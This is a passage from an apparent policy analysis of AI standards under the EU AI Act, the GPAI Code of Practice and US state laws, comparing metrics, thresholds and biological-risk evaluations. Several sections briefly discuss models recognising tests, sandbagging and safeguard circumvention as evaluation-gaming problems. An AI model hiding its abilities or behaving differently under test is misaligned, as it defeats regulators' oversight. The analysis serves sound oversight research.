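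The cases suggest that a rule can safely require a result without naming a test if somebody can measure the result, the inspector is competent to judge it, and failures are discovered before they cause serious harm.

| Subject | Can someone measure the result? | Is the inspector competent? | Does failure show in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx from cars | Yes, with instruments on the road | Yes, but regulators relied on the laboratory | No, it took nearly seven years |
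| Moisture in New Zealand buildings | Yes, though often only after years | Often not | Often not |
| AI that ranks job applicants | Partly, from records of its decisions | It varies | Sometimes, if an auditor checks the records |
| AI help with biological weapons | Only through a substitute test | Few people are | Probably not |

Hiring software partly meets the conditions. An auditor can compare how often the system selects men and women with similar qualifications, and can do so in time for the company to correct the system. Accuracy is harder to judge because the employer never sees how well the rejected applicants would have done. Required monitoring of results could still catch many failures, so the lack of a named test matters less.

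Inspectors' competence is a problem for both kinds of AI. To judge a company's own biology test, an inspector needs to understand both virology and how to get a model to perform at its best. Confirming that the company ran a named test correctly takes less expertise, because the test's developers have already made the hardest decisions. If companies can choose their inspectors, they could also repeat New Zealand's race to the bottom.

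### Harms that nobody can wait for

The third condition fails for a rare catastrophe. A rule could state the outcome, as in "the model shall not help anyone to build a biological weapon", but a regulator has to judge compliance before an attack happens. Years without an attack would also be weak evidence that the developer had complied. If a system had a 5% chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, it would have about a 60% chance of going ten years without one.

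Somebody therefore has to predict the outcome from a test or a model of the risk. A participant in the 2002 workshop worried that this leads to "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company interprets its data so that its product looks safe, when an observer with less at stake would see problems. A company can do this without lying, by running several reasonable tests and giving more weight to the reassuring ones.

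This weakens the case for stating only the outcome. A rule about catastrophic harm always depends on some substitute test, so if a standard doesn't name one, the company chooses it. Fire safety has the same problem, because burning down a building to test whether people can escape isn't practical. The performance-based code of the National Fire Protection Association, an American non-profit group, therefore specifies eight fire scenarios against which engineers must evaluate a design, according to May. Engineers can choose the design, but they can't omit a scenario because the design might fail it.

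The fire code leaves open the harder question of how many deaths are tolerable. In a survey that May cites, only 20% of the officials who help prepare such codes were comfortable giving a number. The European draft on AI risk management leaves the same question open. A committee could still follow the fire code's example and name the scenarios before agreeing on a threshold.

Nuclear regulators also count warning signs, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. AI developers could count the times people get past a model's safeguards and obtain dangerous help. These counts would be useful evidence, but they would arrive only after release, and a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download can't see what most users do with it.

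### How far regulators can prevent gaming

If catastrophic risks need a substitute test, regulators have to protect it from gaming by the companies that take it. They could keep the questions hidden, change them regularly or have an outsider run the test. Each method helps against some kinds of gaming but not others.

Hiding a test's questions stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on similar questions, and the model can still recognise the style of a test. Secrecy can also end with the first use, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can usually record the questions. And committees can't easily cite a secret test in a standard.

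Changing the questions limits the damage from a leak, but the new set must be equally hard. If it is easier, a threshold such as 22.1% unintentionally becomes stricter. Evaluators can check by running the same older models on both sets, then adjust the threshold if the scores differ. This takes work, and few people are qualified to write difficult virology questions.

New questions also do not fix unequal access. Chatbot Arena constantly gets new prompts from its users, and its designers wanted to avoid the weaknesses of fixed benchmarks, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) explains. Companies could still fit their models to the kinds of prompts Arena users write, and those with more data had an advantage.

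An outside tester can stop a company from hiding bad runs or choosing a convenient protocol. Thompson and colleagues' study is encouraging because a small team with a modest budget exposed a fraud that regulators had missed for years. The EU now allows independent groups to test cars, although the European Court of Auditors expects the high cost to limit how many do.

AI is harder for outsiders to test than cars. Thompson and colleagues could test cars already on sale. The equivalent for AI is to use a released model through an ordinary account, without telling the developer. This makes it difficult for the developer to give testers special treatment, but by then the model is already public. An ordinary account also includes the developer's safeguards, so testers can't see what the model would do without them. Before release, outsiders depend on the developer for access and have to trust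 that the version they test is the one the public will get.

None of these methods stops a model from recognising a test. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use, for example by copying the format and length of real requests, but a request for help with a dangerous virus may look suspicious however they phrase it.

Regulators could also borrow from the rules on cars by banning defeat devices for AI, which would make it illegal to train a model to behave differently under test. Since 2016, carmakers seeking EU approval have had to declare how their emissions controls change with conditions, and AI developers could be required to declare any training on test material. These duties would give regulators grounds to punish deliberate cheating. They wouldn't help if a model had learned to recognise tests without its developer's knowledge, because the developer would have nothing to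 declare.

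## The European dispute over how precise standards must be

Because of the presumption of conformity, a loose testing requirement has legal consequences in the EU. The Commission decides which standards to cite, and to decide sensibly it must know what each one requires. If it cited a standard that required only "appropriate testing", it would extend the presumption to any test that a company could call appropriate. EU law therefore creates pressure for precise standards, even though committee procedure tends to produce vague ones.

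*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) explains that providers of some high-risk systems can check their own products instead of undergoing an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. If the standard is vague, these providers choose the test and also judge whether it was a good choice.

### What the Commission asked for

In 2025 the European Commission replaced its first request for AI standards, C(2023) 3215, with C(2025) 3871 to reflect the final text of the AI Act. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, covers the same ten subjects, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and quality management.

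An annex requires the standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. Each standard must state which legal requirements its clauses cover and which it leaves out. The annex also discourages chains of normative references, because readers would have to go from one document to the next to find out what is compulsory. The drafts on risk management and logging cite each other, which fits poorly with that condition.

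The Commission accepts that a committee can't always consider each intended purpose of an AI system, so it doesn't ask for a test for every use. At a minimum, the standards must cover a range of technical options that a provider can assess and implement. They "shall also possibly include guidance" on how to choose among the options, which makes that guidance optional. A standard could therefore list ten accuracy metrics, meet the minimum, and let each company report the one that makes its system look best.

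The request goes further on accuracy. Standards must make providers choose and declare their metrics and the levels they achieve, and measure both reliably. "Where justified", standards must also establish metrics for particular kinds of system and measure accuracy against "suitably defined levels". A committee could cite this passage as authority to name a test and a pass mark for tumour detectors, or decline to name them by saying they weren't justified. The request promises similar specific requirements for human oversight, but its section on that subject contains none, presumably because of an editing slip.

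The request is also inconsistent about neutrality. One of its recitals, which give the reasons for the decision, describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", while the annex asks for specifications that are "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based". "Technology-neutral" and "technology-based" are compatible if "neutral" means neutral between vendors, since a standard can set out a method for testing image classifiers without favouring any company's product. That reading fits the recital's subject, fair competition. "Performance-based" and "process-based" are harder to reconcile. The annex should carry more weight because it contains the conditions, but a committee member can find support in the request for either a precise standard or a loose one.

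### How the Commission checks a standard

The Court of Justice gave the Commission a strong reason to look closely at the standards it cites. In *James Elliott Construction*, which began as an Irish contract dispute between a builder and a supplier of stone aggregate, the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. According to Gornet and Maxwell, it also found that the Commission has significant control over how those standards are developed.

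Less than four weeks after the ruling, the European Commission had a checklist for deciding whether to cite a standard. The *OJEU citation EC checklist* (2016) requires officials to verify which legal requirements a standard covers before they publish its reference, and says that the normative text should always remain "a neutral technical specification". The timing suggests a connection, but a 2012 EU regulation already required the Commission to assess standards, so the ruling may only have reinforced an existing duty.

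Outside consultants do much of the detailed work. CEN-CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*, where "HAS" refers to harmonised standards, describes how a contractor selects and hires them. The committee first checks its draft against a common checklist, and a consultant then finds it either compliant or lacking in compliance. CEN-CENELEC tell drafters that a compliant standard must contain "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) identifies two central criteria in the checklist: the mandatory text must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the risk assessment must be complete.

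CEN-CENELEC's *Presentation of the new EC/HAS ESOs Common checklist* (2023) reports that negative assessments of drafts rose in the last stages before publication, mainly because of problems with CEN and CENELEC's own drafting rules. Under those rules, requirements must already be verifiable, so part of the pressure for precision comes from the standards bodies themselves.

Some people in standardisation think the Commission has gone too far. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) challenges the Commission's claimed assessment powers and argues that the Commission may not duplicate or replace the standards bodies' work. Gornet and Maxwell instead point out that the Commission lacks the staff and technical resources to examine every standard thoroughly. Both complaints could be right, because officials with too little time and expertise can still delay a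 good draft.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), calls for requirements that are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". A document that contains only guidance can't support the presumption of conformity, and a long list of abstract requirements would be counterproductive. But the JRC concedes that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It mainly wants standards to ensure that providers choose metrics and thresholds they can show are appropriate.

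A standard can be demanding without naming a test. It could, for instance, require providers to report the share of real cases their system finds wherever a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. That rule would suit many sectors, and an assessor could use it to reject a bad choice of metric. Pouget and Zuhdi give an example without such a rule. A transparency standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers defines five measurable tiers but doesn't tie them to risk, so an assessor can establish which tier a system has reached but not whether that tier is high enough.

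The Commission decided to cite EN 18286, a quality management standard that, at least in draft, left every test and pass mark to the provider. So the Commission's "objectively verifiable" criterion apparently doesn't require a quality management standard to name its tests. The accuracy and robustness standards will be a harder case, because they cover the product's performance.

### One standard for every sector, or one for each

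The arguments for general standards are efficiency and coherence. High-risk AI includes exam marking, border control and credit scoring. The committee struggled to finish one quality management standard, so it could hardly write a separate set for every use. With general standards, a company that sells both hiring and exam-marking software can use the same process for both, and an assessor who has learned to read one company's file can read another's. General standards also cover products that nobody had thought of when the committee met. The JRC therefore wants a small number of general standards at the core, with more specific documents where necessary.

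Tamponi and colleagues accept that general standards are easier to develop and maintain, but they doubt that one text can be both general and precise. They focus on robustness, which they divide into what has to stay stable and which changes it has to withstand. To show how much these two parts vary, they compare two published studies of medical image classifiers. Both classifiers use convolutional neural networks, a common design for image recognition, to detect signs of disease.

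| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Slides of stained tissue | Chest X-rays |
| Main concern | Someone alters an image to mislead the system | Patients differ from those in the training data |
| Robustness test | Six kinds of attack, each at three strengths | Train on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, test on X-rays from the United States |
| Measure | AUROC before and after, and how often the attacks succeed | AUROC before and after |

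If a standard required only "a robustness test", the provider of the tuberculosis system could run the attacks, pass, and never find out that the system fails on patients from another country. This is a good argument against leaving the choice of test entirely to the provider.

It is a weaker argument against general standards as such. Both studies compare AUROC before and after a change, so a general standard could require that comparison and leave a medical standard to name the changes. The medical standard might reasonably require both tests for both systems. The kidney researchers trained their system on one collection of slides and tested it on another, so differences between hospitals mattered there too, and somebody could tamper with an X-ray.

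Gornet (2024), in *Too broad to handle*, argues that the standards have to stay general because the AI Act sorts high-risk systems by sector but gives them all the same obligations. She proposes refocusing standards on particular sectors, where they could contain stricter requirements.

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) propose dividing the work between two layers. A general standard would define families of tests, such as tests of how a system handles unfamiliar data or whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Sector-specific documents, called profiles, would set the thresholds. A profile for medical triage could require a minimum sensitivity (the share of sick people the system detects) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) for stated ranges of disease prevalence. A profile for railways could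 use the same tests with different numbers, so laboratories could reuse their tools.

This layered proposal fits the evidence best of those on offer. CEN's computer vision draft shows that a committee can be specific when its subject is narrow. But the general part comes first, and each company sets its own threshold until somebody writes the profile. Bisconti and Galisai also see a risk that the authority for a sector and the authority for AI will each assume the other is responsible for a control.

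Companies that sell worldwide benefit from reusing international standards and the practices they already follow. Bisconti and Galisai partly agree with them, arguing that European standards should import international clauses where they can, which would spare companies from conflicting demands and bring supporting tools to market sooner. But they insist on precision where European law has no international counterpart. They warn that a vague link between a standard and the law weakens the presumption of conformity and increases the risk of litigation. A company that lobbies for loose wording may therefore get less legal protection than it expected.

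The JRC objects to reuse mainly because existing international standards tend to protect the organisation that uses AI, whereas the AI Act protects the people affected by it. For example, a bank can manage the risk of a lawsuit well and still turn down good applicants. The Commission's request allows CEN and CENELEC to build on ISO and IEC standards only if those standards are compatible with the Act's purpose. Reuse may not save time either, since harmonised standards based on ISO and IEC work have taken longer than average to draft.

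According to Pouget and Zuhdi, some standards organisations went further and suggested that the EU shouldn't use its product safety framework for AI if it was going to require "subjective testing" and "insist on such a high level of legal certainty". The objection has some merit, because when experts disagree about whether a test works, writing it into a standard makes the result look more certain than it is. But the AI Act does use that framework, and companies still get the presumption of conformity.

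### Whether a standards body should set the threshold

Some thresholds are hard to set because the science is young, and others because setting them means deciding how much harm people have to accept. Many critics think a private committee should not make that decision, and Pouget and Zuhdi found that drafters at CEN and CENELEC agreed. The drafters were reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority to interpret the law. Consumer and digital rights groups also wanted such decisions to stay within the democratic process. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) raises the same doubts about the standards bodies' expertise and legitimacy.

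In her thesis *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, which includes interviews with members of the European committee, Gornet (2025) argues that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid hard value choices. She warns that the resulting standards may largely repeat the ethical and legal principles they were supposed to make usable.

Gornet and Maxwell make the best case for leaving thresholds out, because they show how choosing a formula can involve an unstated value judgment. Suppose one face recognition system makes errors on 1% of people in each of three groups and 9% of people in a fourth, while a rival makes errors on 3% of every group. If the groups count equally, both systems average 3%, so a fairness measure based on the average rates them the same. A measure based on the gap between the highest and lowest error rates gives the first system eight percentage points and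 the second zero. Both formulas are mathematically sound, but a committee that picks the average has decided that the score doesn't need to show when one group is served much worse than the others.

The gap measure is also flawed, because a slight change in the test can alter it a great deal. Gornet and Maxwell want standards to define the measures, so that everyone calculates them the same way, and to let regulators and judges decide which measure matters and what score is acceptable. They also worry that a company that met a fairness threshold would declare its product "fair enough" and stop improving it.

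Gornet and Maxwell accept that product standards often set thresholds, for fire resistance for example, but think this is nearly impossible for AI because its behaviour is probabilistic and depends on the situation. Their argument is convincing for discrimination, where the law itself depends heavily on context, but less convincing for safety. HIV tests are also probabilistic, in that some results are wrong, and the EU's specifications for them contain acceptance thresholds. Setting a threshold for a probabilistic product is possible, but it takes more work because it requires a stated population and a large enough sample.

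If a standard leaves out the threshold, the provider makes the value choice, so it is still a private decision. A regulator or judge may get to review that choice only after people have complained.

### What an assessor can check

An assessor might have to decide whether the maker of a skin cancer app has carried out "appropriate testing". *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of product to examine four choices behind an accuracy figure: the metrics, the balance between them, how the provider measures them, and the threshold. The paper begins with an app that claimed 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that a system could get a similar score by never detecting it.

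In an invented example, a test set contains 10,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas the system finds and the share of harmless moles it clears.

| System | Melanomas found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no melanoma" | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.8% | 0 | 50% |
| Cautious | 18 of 20 | 400 | 96.0% | 0.08 | 93% |
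| Selective | 10 of 20 | 20 | 99.7% | 0.40 | 75% |

The assessor can recalculate every number in the table and confirm that the provider has named and justified its metrics, as the AI Act's documentation rules require. These checks are enough to reject plain accuracy, which ranks the useless system first. They don't settle which of the other two systems is better, because F1 ranks the selective one higher and balanced accuracy ranks the cautious one higher.

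The disagreement is about how bad each kind of error is. The cautious system misses eight fewer melanomas but raises 380 more false alarms, so it is better if missing a melanoma is more than 47.5 times as bad as a false alarm (380 / 8). Most people would probably say that it is, but testing cannot confirm this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that some people reject the idea of weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

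The assessor can check some facts about the test data. For example, the assessor can tell from the records whether photographs of the same patient appear in both the training set and the test set, which can inflate the results. Sample size is also easy to check, and here it is too small. The cautious system found 18 of 20 melanomas, or 90%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If the provider had set a minimum of 80%, the assessor couldn't tell whether the system met it. If two of the 20 melanomas came from patients with dark skin, a single miss would cut the result for that group from 100% to 50%. The assessor has to rely largely on judgement to decide whether the photographs resemble those that future users will take.

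The right threshold depends on what the app is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year. An app that replaced those examinations should do better than the dermatologists. A less accurate app might still be worth having if it only gave an extra check to people who would otherwise just see their general practitioner. An assessor can confirm that the provider wrote down its threshold before seeing the results and that the system met it, but the standard offers little guidance on whether the threshold was high enough.

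Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standards to leave these choices to providers, and they conclude that prescribed metrics and uniform thresholds can't work across high-risk AI. They are surely right that one number can't fit every sector, but their conclusion doesn't follow for melanoma detection alone. A medical standard could require providers to report the share of melanomas their system detects, with a confidence interval and separate results for different skin colours, and to ensure that no patient's photographs appear in both the training set and the test set. The assessor would then have much less to judge, even without a threshold.

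In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) did an assessment of this kind on a real system, from an art installation in which a film changes its story according to the viewer's facial expression. The stakes were low, but the AI Act classes emotion recognition as high-risk. They used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and covered two of the catalogue's six subjects, reliability and fairness. The catalogue isn't a harmonised standard, so passing it brings no presumption of conformity.

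The original system sorted faces into four emotions with a documented accuracy of about 54%, roughly twice what guessing would achieve. When Autischer and colleagues tested a reconstruction of it, they found that its confidence in its answers averaged only about 27%, close to the 25% expected from a system with no preference among the four. They concluded that the system wasn't dependable and that a review of the documents alone could have missed this.

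The finding is useful, but the 27% may partly reflect how the original system was trained rather than how reliable it is. The training method ignored the scale of the model's outputs, on which confidence normally depends. An assessor would need to know a fair amount about machine learning to notice this, and wouldn't learn from the phrase "appropriate testing" that there was anything to check.

Autischer and colleagues then rebuilt the system with a larger network and better data. Accuracy rose to 68.2%, above a minimum of 60%, and confidence rose to 78.7%. By their assessment, the new version met the catalogue's criteria for both subjects. But it was right on only 54.9% of blurred images and 45.6% of faces of people aged 70 or over, so it would fail if the 60% minimum applied to every age group.

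They left the age gap alone because they couldn't find more training data and older people weren't the installation's main audience, and they noted that anyone using the system elsewhere would have to fix it first. That is sensible for an art installation, but a care home that bought the same system would need to fix it, and the AI Act contains no 60% minimum for any group. The rise in confidence isn't clearly an improvement either. If the 78.7% is an average over the same test images, the system is now more confident than its accuracy justifies.

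The exercise still gives some support to process requirements. The catalogue's questions led Autischer and colleagues to collect information on age, sex and race that the original project lacked, and to run tests that nobody had run before. But they wanted to find problems, and a company with a launch date might not look as hard for them when answering the same questions.

### Common specifications and benchmarks

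If CEN and CENELEC don't produce a harmonised standard, or produce an insufficient one, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own requirements, called common specifications. Gornet and Maxwell note that this includes cases where the standards don't adequately address fundamental rights. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a provider that follows common specifications also gets the presumption of conformity. A provider that doesn't follow them has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so they are harder to ignore than a harmonised standard.

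Common specifications would address part of the objection about legitimacy, because the Commission is a public body accountable to the European Parliament. Pouget and Zuhdi recommend that the Commission consider common specifications or guidelines for risks to fundamental rights, with civil society helping to set the thresholds. They suggest, for example, that a consistent 20% gap between protected groups' scores could trigger an investigation of a system that evaluates job performance, while the limit for access to medical care might be much lower. The EU's detailed rules for HIV and COVID-19 tests are common specifications.

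The Commission would still need experts to write common specifications, and those experts would face the same disagreements about methods as the committee does. But the Commission could decide without waiting for consensus among national standards bodies. Article 41 allows this only if the Commission has first requested a harmonised standard on the subject. It had made no such request for general-purpose models, so the fallback was not yet available for them in October 2026.

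Article 15(2) comes closer to the idea of a named test, since it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and other ways of measuring accuracy and robustness. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't settle what counts as an appropriate benchmark or who should build and maintain one. In early 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues still found it uncertain whether anyone was developing benchmarks under this provision.

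Article 15(2) might eventually make it easier for a committee to name a test, because a benchmark with the Commission's support could gain the wide acceptance that a normative reference requires. The provision does not by itself oblige any company to run a benchmark. It also applies only to high-risk systems, so it does not require the Commission to encourage tests of whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a biological weapon.

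## Dangerous-capability evaluations that no standard can yet demand

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, such as red teaming. Such models are, roughly, those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

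Article 55 refers to "standardised protocols" but doesn't name any, so it falls short of level 4, where a rule fixes the test and its protocol. A harmonised standard could name the protocols, but the Commission had not requested one for these models by October 2026.

Until such a standard exists, developers can rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance or convince the Commission that another approach is adequate. The Commission presents its Code of Practice as comparable to harmonised standards, but the European Parliament points out that only harmonised standards give developers a presumption of conformity. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

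### What the Code of Practice requires

Independent experts spent nine months drafting the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, the Commission also uses the Code to assess the alternatives adopted by companies that don't sign.

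Every signatory must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The table places this requirement and other parts of the chapter on the five levels.

| Part of the Code | What it fixes | What the developer still chooses | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four risks to assess | The scenarios and any further risks | 2 |
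| Kinds of method | Some open-ended testing | All other methods, with a list of examples | 2, with a menu at 3 |
| Scientific rigour | Tests must be valid and reproducible | The tests and their protocols | 1 |
| Drawing out full ability | Effort that at least matches that of likely misusers | The misuse scenario and the techniques | Partly 4 |
| Outside evaluators | Independent experts must also test, with exceptions | The evaluators | 1 |
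| Limits on risk | Measurable tiers of capability | The measures and the numbers | 1 |
| Exemption for "similarly safe" models | Benchmark scores no higher than an earlier model's | The benchmarks and the earlier model | 5 in form only |
| Updates | A review of the company's own framework at least yearly | What to change | 1 |

The example methods include question sets, benchmarks, red teaming, human uplift studies and simulations. The only compulsory method is open-ended testing, in which evaluators search the model for unexpected behaviour. Other evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art" and suit the model and the risk.

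The most demanding rules cover how evaluators draw out a model's abilities, and they stop a developer from getting a low score just by putting little effort into the test. If the likely misusers could retrain the model or connect it to other software, the evaluators must be able to do the same. They must also minimise the risk that the model hides its abilities during the test (known as sandbagging). But the developer writes the misuse scenario, so it can reduce the effort required by assuming a less skilled attacker.

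Outside evaluators should get adequate access, including to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code gives 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. A developer can go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Some companies now go further than the Code by letting assessors work inside the company.

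A developer can also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must not score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks. This is a numerical test, but the developer chooses the benchmarks, and a large improvement might not show on a saturated one.

The developer also sets its own limits on risk. It defines tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains how it uses them to decide which risks are acceptable. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. One company could therefore set its critical tier at a score of 50% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while another could set it at the ability to guide a novice through the laboratory work.

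The drafters were specific about other subjects. The appendix on protecting models from theft lists encryption "with at least 256-bit security", a particular kind of chip for storing the keys, and checks on access rights at least every six months. A developer may replace a listed measure if the alternative achieves the same objective. The appendix on evaluations, by contrast, names no tests. The most likely reason is that security engineers have agreed on encryption for decades, while biologists and AI researchers are still arguing about how to test a model for virology.

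The drafters also had little need to worry about small companies. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting group's chairs say they expected these duties to cover only about 5 to 15 providers.

The chairs also wanted the Commission to adopt a procedure for updating the Code. They recommended regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and guidance from the AI Office in between. Two years is quick for a standard but longer than the 14 months that FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted. The Code's phrase "state of the art" partly solves this problem, because the duty becomes stricter as methods improve without anyone having to edit the text.

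The drawback is that someone has to decide what the state of the art is. Even simpler parts of the Code have needed explaining. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published 15 months after the Code, covers only the commitment on who in a company is responsible for managing risk.

### California and New York

The two main American state laws leave even more to the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage through certain causes, such as expert-level help with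 a biological weapon. When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. New York will require companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

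Both laws are at level 1, and partly at level 2 because they name the catastrophes a framework must address. Neither prescribes a test. They mostly turn an existing practice into a legal duty, since twelve companies had already published such frameworks by the end of 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

The laws make a company's promises enforceable, but this gives companies a reason to promise less. If a company's framework commits it to an eight-week trial with 150 novices before every major release, it breaks the law by skipping one, while a company that commits only to "appropriate evaluations" can skip the trial and still argue that it followed its framework. The more careful company therefore takes on more legal risk, and its lawyers will probably warn it about this.

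### Two developers and one clause

Suppose two developers have signed the Code and must test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Developer A runs the Virology Capabilities Test, a multiple-choice test in which the model has to pick every correct statement. Developer B runs a controlled trial of novices, with the same design and results as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

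| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The model scores 44%, and expert virologists average 22% | 5.2% of novices with the model complete the core tasks, and 6.6% of those without it |
| What it supports | The model answers hard laboratory questions better than experts do | The model probably doesn't cause a very large rise in the number of novices who succeed |
| What it leaves open | Whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory | Whether the model has a moderate effect, or helps more skilled people |

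A's result could overstate the danger. In Zhang and colleagues' study of on-screen biology tasks, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so a model's own score isn't a good guide to how well a novice will do with its help. But that gap could close as people learn to use the models better, and A's test would not measure the change.

B's result is less reassuring than it looks. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet-only group to finish, but only 6.6% did. They calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. The novices with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and they succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

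Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They caution against using the trial to estimate worst-case risk. Developer B could omit most of this from its summary and still report the main result accurately.

A regulator can't tell from these results which model is more dangerous. A's result is the percentage of questions it answered correctly, compared with experts' scores, while B's is a difference between two groups of beginners, and no formula converts one into the other. The two results could even have come from the same model, since OpenAI's o3 got A's score and was among the models Hong and colleagues gave their participants.

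Both developers can reasonably claim to have followed the Code, which lists benchmarks and human uplift studies among its examples. The regulator could object that A's test lacks external validity, because answering questions isn't laboratory work, or that B's trial was too small. Each company could reasonably respond, and the Code sets no minimum that would resolve the dispute.

But A has to explain an alarming score and will probably have to add safeguards, while B can argue for lighter ones. If B's argument works, A has a reason to run a trial next time and to keep it small, because small trials rarely find a statistically significant effect even when there is one.

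Time pressure pushes developers towards tests like A's. Hong and colleagues' trial ran for 39 sessions over eight weeks, about twice the 20 business days in the Code. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before it ended.

### How much developers' tests vary

Real developers differ less dramatically, but still enough to make their results hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published with o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025. These were among the most detailed reports available, so practice elsewhere was probably worse.

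All three companies used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its scores but no expert scores, so readers of its report could learn only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models. OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test.

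OpenAI's o3 report shows how much the question format matters. OpenAI asked o3 and its predecessor, o1, to choose one answer per question, and both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no more dangerous. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, in which a model must find all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had hidden this improvement, probably because both models were near the highest score it could usefully measure. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it.

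These scores show a weakness in the Code's exemption for "similarly safe" models. One condition is that a new model must not score higher than the old one, which o3 would have met on OpenAI's version of the test but failed by nine percentage points on SecureBio's. The exemption has other conditions, and a careful developer would run several benchmarks, but the choice of answer format could still affect whether a model needs outside evaluation.

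Companies also count attempts differently. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code's rules on drawing out a model's ability. It notes that Anthropic reported some CBRN results as "pass@5", which normally counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt scores 20% on one attempt and 67% on pass@5. Either figure may be appropriate, depending on whether someone misusing the model could tell which of five answers was right. But a table that put one company's 20% beside another's 67% would not be a valid comparison of their models.

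Results reported in 2026 are still hard to compare. Reflection's small study of its Beam model, for instance, had no internet-only group, so its result can't be compared directly with Hong and colleagues'. GovAI concluded in October 2026 that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across providers because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Safeguards are no easier to compare, since GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether they work.

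Some researchers have started by trying to improve how developers report their evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which drew on consultation with 23 experts, proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks with 28 criteria, some of which are alternatives. Developers have to explain, among other things, which threat the test is relevant to, how they scored the answers, which safeguards were active, how they drew out the model's ability and what result would have changed their conclusion.

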